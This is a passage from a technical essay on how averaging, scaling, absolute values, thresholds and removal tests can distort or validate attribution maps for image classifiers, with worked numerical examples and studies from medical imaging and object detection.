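Later work covers procedures closer to laboratory practice. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis from a single alignment to many rounds, in which each estimate is used to compute the next. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026), Yin and Ling replaced shifts with rotations and projections of sets of points. They proved that the expected average keeps the template's principal directions, although it may stretch them by different amounts. Adding observations reduces the random scatter around this false pattern but does not remove the pattern. A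 weak real signal also has little effect if the template is rich enough, because a signal of amplitude η shifts the expected average only by an amount of order η². A signal of 0.1, for example, has an effect of order 0.01.

Aligning attribution maps by their brightest pixels can cause the same problem as aligning them to a portrait, and it is a more natural choice. Suppose someone shifts thousands of 28 × 28 maps of pure noise so that each map's brightest pixel is in the centre. The mean map will have a value of about 3.2 at the centre and almost zero everywhere else, so the network will appear to rely on one small spot.

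### When the network does the selecting

The spike-triggered average and the classification image use the same arithmetic and are sound under the right conditions. Suppose a unit has weights w of unit length and fires when Σ wᵢxᵢ exceeds 2. If the inputs are white noise, the mean of the inputs that make it fire is 2.37w. The mean is again a copy of the template, but it is evidence about the unit because this template is the unit's own weights, which the researcher did not supply.

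This depends on the unit responding more strongly as the input moves along w. Consider a unit that responds to the square, y = z², where z = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The response-weighted mean of the inputs is

E[z²x] / E[z²] = E[z³] w / E[z²] = 0

because z and −z are equally likely and produce the same response. The average is blank, although the unit depends on nothing except the direction w. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, describe the same failure for complex cells, a type of nerve cell in the visual cortex. In their model, the cell fires when either of two filters gives a large positive or negative value, and its spike-triggered average is zero.

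Averaging squares instead of raw values recovers the direction w. For the squaring unit, the response-weighted mean of the squared projection is E[z⁴] / E[z²] = 3 along w and 1 along every direction perpendicular to it. This approach, which neuroscientists call spike-triggered covariance, needs Gaussian inputs.

The average also depends on which inputs we use. Take the classifier f = X₁ − 1.01X₂ from the suppressor example, where X₂ carries no information about the class on its own. If we feed it white noise and average the inputs it assigns to class +1, we get (0.56, −0.57), which points in the same direction as the weights. If we instead average the real cases it assigns to class +1, we get (1.01, 0). The suppressor X₂ now averages 0 even though the classifier uses it, and an exact copy of X₁ that the classifier does not use would average 1.01.

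When inputs are Gaussian, multiplying the average of the inputs that make a unit fire by the inverse of the input covariance matrix corrects for correlations between features. Photographs and sounds are not Gaussian, so the correction can fail for them. Suppose x₁ has a standard normal distribution, x₂ = x₁² − 1, and a unit fires whenever x₁ exceeds 2, ignoring x₂. The two features are uncorrelated, but the inputs that make the unit fire average (2.37, 4.75). The correction divides each value by the feature's variance, which is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and gives (2.37, 2.37). The ignored feature therefore appears exactly as important as the one the unit uses.

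Sharpee and colleagues measured this kind of error in a simulated visual cell whose filter they had chosen. They showed it patches of photographs and computed the average that an unlimited amount of data would give. The plain average was too broad, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. After the standard correction, its overlap with the true filter was 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. A different method, which searches for the direction that carries the most information about the cell's response, reached 0.92 with about 50,000 spikes. They also played recordings of English and Russian prose to a simulated auditory cell. The two languages gave different averages for the same cell, and neither matched its filter.

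### Noise averages from trained networks

A trained classifier is much more complicated than a single unit. Borji and Lin's averages for handwritten digits mostly looked like digits, but their averages for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, did not resemble the classes. Used as templates, the CIFAR-10 averages classified 23.7 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 28.7 per cent for the mean photograph of each class and 10 per cent for guessing. Borji and Lin suggest that the difference between digits and photographs may arise because digits are better aligned within their frames than objects in photographs are.

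The averages lose information even for a simple classifier. The noise averages from logistic regression were 47.6 per cent accurate when used as templates to classify digits, while the classifier's own weights were 83.8 per cent accurate as templates. A million artificial images were far too few for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The network ResNet-152 assigned no images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no average, and the remaining templates raised accuracy only from 0.10 to 0.18 per cent. DenseNet-201 assigned no images to 998 classes.

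Borji and Lin also built noise out of patterns found in the training images to get clearer pictures from fewer trials. The digit templates improved from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent. About 100 images from a briefly trained generative model were enough. But these inputs contain faint digits before the network processes them, so if their average looks like a 3, the shape may have come partly from the generator.

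Their best evidence that the technique can reveal a feature the network uses comes from planted patches. They put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those images as ones. The trained network then classified zeros with the patch as ones. When the researchers fed it white noise, the averages showed strong activity where the patch had been. The mean gradient over the training images showed only a slight trace of the patch. White noise contains no patches, so the inputs cannot explain the result. For single units, the averages also reproduced the filters the network had learned, as the theory predicts for a unit close to linear.

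Even so, a network may respond to white noise differently from how it responds to real inputs. The digit network classified most of the noise as an 8, which is little evidence of which features it uses to tell an 8 from a 3 in real handwriting.

### Averaging over aligned inputs

Most mean attribution maps in medicine come from real scans that researchers have aligned to a common brain or body. Alignment makes the maps comparable, but it also favours whatever is in the same place in all of them. Suppose that 100 maps each give a score of 10 to one lesion, in a different place each time, and a score of 1 to every point on the outline of the brain. In the mean map, the score of each lesion falls to 0.1 and the outline stays at 1, so the outline is ten times as strong as the lesions, even though the lesion scored higher in every individual map.

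Photographs have the same problem if the object is usually in the centre. The network's design can also add a pattern. If a convolutional layer moves a 3×3 filter two pixels at a time, it covers some pixels once and others two or four times. This can add a faint grid to every map, and averaging makes the grid clearer because it is in the same place each time.

In *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients* (2020), Lopatina, Ropele and colleagues trained networks to distinguish people with multiple sclerosis from healthy people, using a type of MRI scan that shows veins and iron deposits. Each group had 66 people, half of them reserved for testing, and the networks were 91 to 95 per cent accurate. Maps of individual people, made with DeepLIFT, mainly highlighted veins and the tissue beside them.

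To find a common pattern, the researchers warped every scan to match one reference subject's brain and applied the same warp to that scan's map. They then smoothed the maps, averaged them over the correctly classified people in each group, and displayed only the highest and lowest 5 per cent of the scores. The mean maps mostly highlighted a band near the surface of the brain, along with some areas around the central veins.

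The individual maps and the mean map suggest different features. Small veins follow different courses in different people, even after registration, so averaging blurs them. The band in the mean map could mark a region that contains many relevant veins, but it could also come from imperfect alignment at the edge of the brain or from a difference in brightness between the groups. Averaging shows roughly where the scores tend to be high among people whom the network classified correctly, but it can't distinguish these explanations. The pattern was similar in networks trained on neighbouring slices, and when the researchers exchanged some people between the training and test sets. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one training run, but shared anatomy would produce an equally stable pattern.

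Leaving out the misclassified people can also distort the averages. Suppose a network's output is z + N, where z is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and N is standard normal noise independent of z. The network classifies a patient correctly only if N is above −1, so N averages 0.29 among correctly classified patients and, by symmetry, −0.29 among correctly classified healthy people. The mean inputs of the two groups therefore differ in N, even though N is unrelated to the disease. This network is 84 per cent accurate, and the distortion shrinks as accuracy rises, so it was probably modest in the multiple sclerosis study. But the excluded cases are also the most likely to reveal evidence that causes the network to make mistakes.

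Lopatina and colleagues had not corrected the scans for uneven brightness across the image, and they worried that the unevenness might differ between the groups. When they corrected it and trained again, the relevant pixels were still close to veins, but accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. Either the correction removed useful information about the disease or the original network had been using the unevenness, and the maps did not show which.

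Averaging attribution maps remains common. *Rhamba* (2026), a study of networks for functional brain scans, smooths, aligns and rescales the maps, averages them over correctly classified people and five training runs, and then displays only the highest values. It leaves out misclassified people with the stated aim of making the explanations reliable. Repeating the training reduces the influence of any one run, but all five runs share the same anatomy and processing.

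Registration can also hide something the network uses. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on scans in which each brain kept its original position and shape. For a network trained on scans with the skull removed, the maps formed separate groups, which seemed to reflect the outline and volume of the brain. When the researchers warped the maps to a standard brain, the groups merged. The network's input scans had not been warped, so it could have relied on the brains' size or position, but no average of the warped maps would reveal that.

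### Mixtures and cancellation

A network may also use different features on different inputs. Suppose it detects a disease from the tissue in 90 scans and from a hospital's marker in the other 10. The attribution map for each of the 90 scans gives the tissue a score of 4 and the marker 0, and the map for each of the other 10 gives the tissue 0 and the marker 4. The mean scores are 3.6 for the tissue and 0.4 for the marker, which match no individual scan. They suggest that the network relies mainly on tissue and slightly on the marker in every scan, when it relies entirely on the marker in 10 of them.

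In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) obtained a mixture of this kind from real photographs. They studied object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. Their average saliency map for giraffes showed whole bodies facing both left and right, because the detector had found giraffes facing each way and averaging superimposed their maps.

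Scores with opposite signs can cancel completely when averaged. If a network computes f = ab, where b is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest, the gradient with respect to a equals b. Its mean is zero, even though changing a changes the output for every input. For example, a might be the brightness of a pixel that counts as evidence for a disease on one type of scanner and against it on another.

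*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found two groups of simulated cases that received similar predictions for different reasons. The first two features had opposite signs in the two groups, so averaging across the groups would tend to cancel the features that distinguish them. Cancellation can also occur between training runs. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) reports that, when networks for brain recordings learned to predict heartbeat peaks, their attribution patterns were identical across runs except for flipped signs. A signed average over those runs could be close to blank even though the runs differed only in sign. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation but discards the direction of the effect.

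### Clustering the maps before averaging

One remedy is to sort the maps into groups and average each group separately. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, computes a map for every input, shrinks the maps, and groups similar ones. A person then inspects each group. Petsiuk and colleagues describe how Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used such clusters to discover that a classifier relied on a watermark in a well-known set of photographs. In the example of the 90 and 10 scans, clustering would give group averages of (4, 0) and (0, 4), along with the number of scans in each group.

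Clustering pixel maps works poorly if two features occupy the same pixels, such as the texture and colour of a background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends clustering the attributions in a deeper layer instead, because the two features may activate different channels there. However, people cannot easily view those attributions as heatmaps.

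Clusters alone are weak evidence. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) clustered the attributions of many fitted models, then repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and still found two clusters on average. The paper also warns that if two features carry overlapping information, models may divide the weight between them differently without using different mechanisms. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) therefore looks for groups that survive small changes to the data. It fitted a simple local model to each of 157 cars to explain predictions of fuel economy, refitted the models after slightly altering the recorded values, and combined the clusterings from all the refits. This removes groups that depend on one particular fit, but it cannot remove a grouping that the method imposes every time, for much the same reason that splitting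 the noise in half did not expose the bias in Topaz.

Clustering can also separate maps for reasons unrelated to the network's strategy. When Petsiuk and colleagues clustered their maps, they found no suspicious features, but mirror-image maps ended up in different groups. A network does not necessarily use different strategies to classify photographs of the same animal facing left and right.

### An average that exposed a planted marker

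Under favourable conditions, a plain average can find a feature that the network uses. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on photographs in which they had added a blue dot to the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant. They then cropped the attribution map for each detected hydrant to the hydrant and some of its surroundings, rescaled the crops to a common size and averaged them. The mean map had a conspicuous bright area in the top left corner.

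The average worked because the researchers had put the dot in the same place relative to every hydrant, and cropping to the box preserved that position. If they had chosen one of the four corners at random each time, the mark at each corner would have been about a quarter as strong. It also helped that they knew what they had planted. When they averaged maps from detectors trained on unaltered photographs, the mean map for sinks was bright above the sink, and they realised only afterwards that the people who labelled the photographs had not counted the tap as part of the sink.

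Two further results confirmed that the detector depended on the dot. Its average precision for hydrants was about 11 per cent lower, in relative terms, on photographs without dots, while its performance on unmarked categories did not fall. When the researchers moved the dot well away from a hydrant, the detector could falsely detect a second hydrant in the empty background.

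## How scaling, absolute values and thresholds shape a map

Researchers usually alter attribution scores before publishing or averaging the maps. For a colour image, a method such as the gradient returns three scores per pixel, some positive and some negative, and a few may be far larger than the rest. A figure needs one brightness per pixel. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a common recipe, taken from Smilkov and colleagues, in which researchers take absolute values, add up the three colour channels, cap the largest scores at the 99th percentile and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. They often then smooth the map, enlarge it to the size of the image, hide everything below a threshold and lay the rest over the image.

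### From raw scores to a published figure

The table shows how most of these steps change the values of six neighbouring pixels. With so few pixels, a cap of 10 is used instead of the 99th percentile. Smoothing replaces each value with the mean of itself and its immediate neighbours.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores (red, green, blue) | 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 | 3, −3, 0 | −4, −3, −1 | 4, 3, 1 | 40, 30, 10 | 1, 1, 0 |
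| Absolute values, summed | 0.4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 2 |
| Capped at 10 | 0.4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Smoothed | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Cut at 0.5 | hidden | hidden | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The finished figure shows a bright patch from C to F that peaks at D. A reader cannot tell from it that C counted against the class, that E scored ten times as much as D, or that B, now hidden, scored three times as much as F.

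The result for B depends on the order of the first two operations. Its scores of 3 and −3 add up to 6 if the program takes absolute values first, and to 0 if it adds the channels first. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), a study of networks that detect defects in grains of barley, lists four ways to pool the channels. For B, the mean is 0, the largest value and the largest absolute value are both 3, and the root mean square is 2.4.

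Dropping the sign can be sensible. If a network recognises a letter in either black or white, its gradient may be negative on a black letter and positive on a white one, and this difference matters little. But for methods that measure contribution, the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed that negative scores often lay right beside positive ones, probably on the two sides of an edge, but that occasionally an entire feature was negative. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they prove redundant.

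Absolute values also affect some methods more than others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes the absolute value of every map and rescales it to 0–1, so that its measures compare where the scores lie rather than how large they are. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so a region that counts against the class is blank in its map. Taking the absolute value of a signed map makes the same region bright.

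These processing choices can decide a study's result. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) tested whether attributions for the objects in a picture predict where people look as they listen to a sentence. It found no effect with the raw attributions, but a consistent effect in all four models after replacing negative attributions with zero. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), a study of heart recordings, taking absolute values lowered one rank correlation to −0.07, although it worked best for attributions from another source. Both studies report results for several versions of the processing. A reader who saw only the best result could not know how much of the agreement came from the processing.

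Capping deals with a different problem. A few pixels have very high scores, while most of the total is spread over pixels with low ones. For a photograph of a fireboat, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues found that the uncapped map looked much like a picture of its top 500 pixels, which held only 7.7 per cent of the total. To cover three quarters of the positive total, they had to include pixels with a twenty-fifth of the highest score, which have a brightness of about 10 out of 255 on a screen and look black. Capping at the 99th percentile raised their brightness to about 50, which is visible, but made the top 1 per cent of pixels indistinguishable. For a photograph of a diseased retina, the uncapped map missed many small haemorrhages, and two ophthalmologists preferred the capped version. They were judging how well the map marked the features that matter for a diagnosis, which may differ from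 the features the network uses.

Smoothing spreads scores to neighbouring pixels, which is why F stayed visible in the table and B did not. The order of smoothing and taking absolute values also matters. If two adjacent pixels score 5 and −5, smoothing first gives about zero, while taking absolute values first gives 5. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values first and then smooths over 4 millimetres, to avoid penalising scores that fall just outside the target region. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues also fill small holes and delete isolated specks, but they warn that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise.

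Enlarging a map adds detail that the attribution method did not compute. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map contains 196 scores, and stretching it over a 224 by 224 image produces 50,176 values, nearly all of them interpolated. An opaque overlay can also cover the part of the image the reader needs to inspect.

### Rescaling each map separately

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) explains that researchers rescale maps one by one because the highest and lowest scores differ vastly between images. The usual formula, min–max scaling, turns a score s into

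(s − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores on that map. Two maps with the same pattern but ranges of 0.001 and 10 become identical. With integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output from the reference input, one of these images may have barely changed the output while the other changed it a great deal.

This loss also affects averages. Suppose one map scores three regions (0.001, 0, 0) and another scores them (0, 0, 10). The mean of the raw maps is (0.0005, 0, 5), and rescaling it to a maximum of 1 gives (0.0001, 0, 1), so the first region is invisible. Rescaling each map before averaging gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). This second average gives full weight to an image on which the method found almost nothing, although there are reasons to weight every image equally.

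*RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) describes such small ranges in the network VGG-19, where Grad-CAM scores were very close to zero. One cause is that the gradient of a probability becomes very small as the probability nears 100 per cent. In a network with two classes, the gradient of the probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Because dividing by a range close to zero is unreliable, Lucas and colleagues add a small constant, 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. A map whose range equals this constant then peaks at 0.5 instead of 1. For a photograph of guitar picks that the network classified with 100 per cent probability, the Grad-CAM map was too faint to see. A weak map can therefore accompany a very confident prediction, so raw size also needs careful interpretation.

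The lowest score can distort a scaled map as much as the range can. Suppose the background of a photograph scores 0 and the object scores 1. If a single pixel scores −3, min–max scaling raises the background to (0 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.75, and a cut at 0.5 selects almost the whole image. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) observed this problem in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They studied networks trained only on class labels, using class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, to locate objects. On photographs of birds, the standard method had an accuracy score of 61.1 with min–max scaling, and a variant called Hide-and-Seek scored 60.6. When Kim and colleagues subtracted a low percentile instead of the minimum, the scores rose to 64.3 and 67.9, which reversed the order of the two methods. They used the best threshold in every case, so the threshold does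 not explain the difference. These scores measure how well a map finds the object, whether or not the network relies on it.

### A stable pattern from noise

Taking absolute values before averaging can turn noise into a pattern. If a pixel's score is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean of its absolute value is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

Suppose the maps contain nothing but noise, with a standard deviation of 1 inside the brain and 3 along its edge. Averaging 100 maps gives these values, with their standard errors:

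| | Inside | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of signed scores | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.30 |
| Mean of absolute scores | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 2.39 ± 0.18 |

If attribution maps are noise centred on zero but with a larger spread along an edge, their signed average approaches zero as the number of maps grows, while the average of their absolute values shows a bright edge. A second batch of scans would show the same edge. Gradient times input can produce this kind of uneven noise. If the gradient is noise with the same spread everywhere, gradient times input has a spread proportional to each pixel's brightness, and the mean of its absolute values looks like the average scan.

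Such a pattern can also be real, because taking absolute values preserves effects whose opposite signs would otherwise cancel across inputs. The absolute average looks the same whether or not the pattern is real. Repeating the analysis on networks with random weights would at least show how much of the pattern appears without training.

### Thresholds that always find something

A threshold that keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels will keep 5 per cent of any map, even one of pure noise. In a 224 by 224 map, that is about 2,500 pixels. Smoothing the noise first groups these pixels into blobs that look like regions.

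The result of a fixed cut after min–max scaling is less predictable because it depends on the most extreme scores. On the same noise, a cut at 0.5 keeps about half the pixels if the scores have signs, but about 3 per cent if the program takes absolute values first. If one pixel scores 100, the cut keeps only that pixel. Papers differ in how they treat the threshold. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* lists papers that use a fixed cut of 0.2, one that searches for the best value and one that does not discuss the threshold.

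### The order of steps in two brain studies

In *Exploiting macro- and micro-structural brain changes for improved Parkinson's disease classification*, Camacho, Wilms and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. The network used six types of image derived from brain scans, along with age and sex, and was 80.8 per cent accurate on new cases. They computed SmoothGrad maps for the test subjects the network classified correctly, rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1, averaged them and removed everything below 0.5. The regions that stood out included the brainstem and the thalamus. The highest-scoring type of image was fractional anisotropy, which measures how strongly water in the tissue diffuses in one direction.

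The maps were rescaled before they were averaged, so a patient with a weak map counted as much as one with a strong map. The 0.5 threshold keeps regions that score fairly high in most patients. A region that reached the maximum in 40 per cent of patients and scored zero in the rest would average 0.4 and be removed.

Camacho and colleagues also compared early-stage patients with the others. Images of water diffusion scored slightly higher in the early group, and images of brain structure scored slightly higher in the later group. After rescaling, these scores are proportions. Suppose diffusion and structure score 2 and 4 in an early patient and 4 and 16 in a later one. Dividing each patient's scores by that patient's maximum gives diffusion 0.5 in the early patient and 0.25 in the later one, although its raw score is twice as high in the later patient. The finding fits the clinical view that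 microscopic changes come first, but it does not establish that diffusion images affected the output more in early patients.

In *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*, Kim and Ye (2020) used a network that predicted a person's sex from the connections between 400 brain regions, with 84.6 per cent accuracy across 942 people. They averaged the maps, rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1 and examined the top 5 per cent, or 20 regions. Rescaling the average cannot change which regions rank highest, but averaging the maps without rescaling them first gives people with stronger maps more influence. The threshold determined the number of regions, and scores declined gradually towards it. In women, the nineteenth region scored 0.781 and the twentieth 0.777.

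Kim and Ye checked whether the same regions recurred in smaller groups. Maps from a tenth of the people shared about 64 per cent of their top regions with the full group, and maps from half the people shared about 90 per cent. Some overlap is automatic because each subset belongs to the full group, but independent noise would produce only about 15 and 40 per cent. The selection is therefore much more stable than independent noise would be, although common anatomy or processing could also make it stable. Counting the selected regions gives weaker evidence. Kim and Ye point out that 13 of the 20 regions for women were in the left hemisphere, in line with earlier research, but 20 coin tosses give 13 or more heads about 13 per cent of the time.

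### Putting maps on a shared scale

Tětková and colleagues recommend dividing all the maps in a set by the same number, either the highest score in the set or, to limit the effect of outliers, the 99th percentile of the scores. A map with a range of 0.001 then looks much fainter than one with a range of 10. But a map whose scores are small only because the network's output is close to its maximum will look blank.

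De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, measured what a shared scale changes. Their concept maps show where a layer of a network responds to a concept, such as stripes, that a user has defined with example images. They compute a lower bound ℓ from images without the concept and an upper bound u from images with it, then set

scaled score = (s − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

with scores below ℓ counted as 0 and scores above u as 1. If ℓ = 2 and u = 10, an image whose highest score is 1.5 stays blank, whereas min–max scaling would raise that score to 1.

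They tested both kinds of scaling on a network trained on images that carried small tags, using 200 images with each tag and 200 without it.

| | Tag C | Tag T |
|---|---|---|
| Error on images with the tag, shared scale | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Error on images with the tag, per-image scale | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Mean activation without the tag, shared scale | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Mean activation without the tag, per-image scale | 0.441 | 0.267 |

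The two scales located the tag about equally well when it was present, but per-image scaling still produced maps with substantial activation when it was absent. A reader could easily conclude from those maps that the network had detected the tag. The result also depends on how the bounds are computed. Computing them from the plain mean of each map raised the activation without the tag to 0.034 for C and 0.017 for T.

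Maps from different attribution methods need a common scale before they are averaged, or the method with the largest numbers will dominate. Tětková and colleagues convert each map to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which preserves the order of the pixels. But this makes about half the scores negative even if every original score was positive, so the sign no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

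Scaling each map separately does not change which parts of that map score highest. Dividing a map by a positive number preserves the order, ratios and signs of its scores. Min–max scaling preserves only the order, and it can turn a pixel with a score of zero mid-grey. Deleting pixels from highest to lowest score therefore gives the same result before and after either kind of scaling. Taking absolute values changes the result, because pixel C, which counted against the class, would be deleted as early as pixel D, which counted for it.

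## Testing a map by removing what it highlights

If a map ranks the parts of an image correctly, covering the highest-ranked parts should change the network's output more than covering other parts of the same size. Removal tests check this. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, credits Samek and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2016. They removed features from the highest score to the lowest and measured how far the output fell. *RISE*, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), then introduced the deletion and insertion tests that many studies now use. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that did not depend on where people expect the evidence to be. Researchers often checked whether a map fell on the object in the picture, but that penalises a correct map if the network recognises a car by the road under it.

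### The procedure

The deletion test works as follows:

1. Divide the image into pixels or small regions and rank them by their scores on the map.
2. Run the network on the intact image and record its output for the predicted class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked region, for example with black, and record the output again.
4. Replace the next region as well, and continue until nothing of the original image is left.
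5. Plot the output against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.
6. Repeat the steps on the same image with control maps, and compare the areas.

If hₖ is the output after k of n equal steps, the area is

(1/n) Σ (hₖ₋₁ + hₖ) / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n. A small area means that the output fell early, which counts in the map's favour.

Suppose an image has four regions. The network's output is 0.1, plus 0.5 if region A is present, 0.2 if B is present and 0.1 if C is present. Region D adds nothing. The map ranks the regions in the order A, B, C, D, while a blob in the centre of the image ranks them in the order B, A, D, C.

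| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Centred blob | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Random, mean of all orders | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the map, the deletion area is (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30. Some studies report the area over the curve instead, which is the mean fall in the output. Here the falls are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so the mean is 0.7.

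The insertion test starts from an image with every region replaced and restores the regions from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The map's curve is 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, and a large area under it is good. When both tests use the same replacement, restoring regions from the top of the ranking produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting them from the bottom. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so on average a random order must get the same area on both tests, as in the table.

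Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured at a single point instead of along a whole curve. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the top-ranked part is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only that part is kept:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top part)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top part alone)

If the top part is region A, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A good map has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. The top part needs a size set in advance, such as 20 per cent of the image, because keeping the whole image would give a perfect sufficiency score of zero.

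The same map can score differently depending on whether a test removes the features it highlights or keeps only those. Cai and colleagues, who study tests that retrain the network on the altered images, point out that a removal test requires the map to identify all the relevant features, while a test that keeps the top features requires only that the identified ones be influential. A map that highlights half of the evidence may therefore do well when its top region is kept and badly when that region is removed, because the other half is still in the image.

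The original deletion and insertion tests also replace missing pixels differently. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value but start the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image. Inserting pixels into a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, if the first region to appear is oval, the network may classify it as a balloon. Starting from a blurred copy leaves fewer sharp edges. For deletion, they found that blurring small regions did not help, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

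### Maps made without consulting the network

Petsiuk and colleagues tested four methods on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. They reported deletion areas of 0.108 for their own method, RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding grey window. RISE dims random combinations of regions, runs the network on each dimmed image and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output. The comparison ranks the four methods, but it includes no control map, so it does not show how much the output would have fallen if the image had been covered in an arbitrary order. RISE may also have had an advantage because both it and the deletion test darken pixels.

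Three controls are common, and each rules out a different trivial reason for success:

- A random map shows how far the output falls when any part of the image disappears.
- A centred blob shows how much a map could gain simply because photographers put objects in the middle.
- An edge map shows how much it could gain by marking outlines, as Guided BackProp maps do even when the weights are random.

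In the four-region example, the centred blob beats the random order by 0.10, even though it uses no information from the network. The map beats the random order by 0.20, so simply guessing that the object is in the middle achieves half of the map's advantage. A fair control should also remove pieces of the same size and shape as those the map highlights. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the difference between covering one large patch and covering many scattered dots.

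### The same maps on two detectors

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, used all three controls. They trained detectors to recognise AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, where a forged picture can lead to a refund, and asked whether an attribution map could serve as evidence for a detector's verdict. They tested the maps on photographs that AI had edited in one area and on photographs that it had generated entirely. All the maps used the same grid of patches, and the researchers replaced whatever they removed with blur.

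For each photograph, they compute the mean fall in the detector's score when they remove patches in the map's order, then subtract the mean fall for the random map. This pairing matters because the score falls far more easily on some photographs than on others. If the falls on three photographs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for a map and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for the random map, the two sets overlap heavily, but the map's fall is 0.1 larger on every photograph.

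They then use a bootstrap to estimate how much the mean advantage depends on the particular photographs in the set. Many of the edited photographs share a background: there are 368 of them but only 217 distinct scenes, and one scene appears in seven. Seven edits of one kitchen table are not seven independent pieces of evidence, so the procedure resamples whole scenes:

1. Average the advantage over the photographs in each scene.
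2. Draw 217 scenes at random, allowing repeats, and take the mean of their averages.
3. Do this 2,000 times and keep the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

A map passes if the whole interval lies above zero. Resampling scenes instead of single photographs widened the intervals by 5 to 64 per cent for scores that measure how well a map locates the edit.

The table gives results for the detector that Kuturin and colleagues finally selected, on 200 edited photographs and 60 generated ones. One of the methods, attention rollout, multiplies together the weights that each layer of a transformer uses to combine information from different patches.

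| Map | Advantage over random, edited | Advantage over random, generated |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
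| Centred blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge map | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

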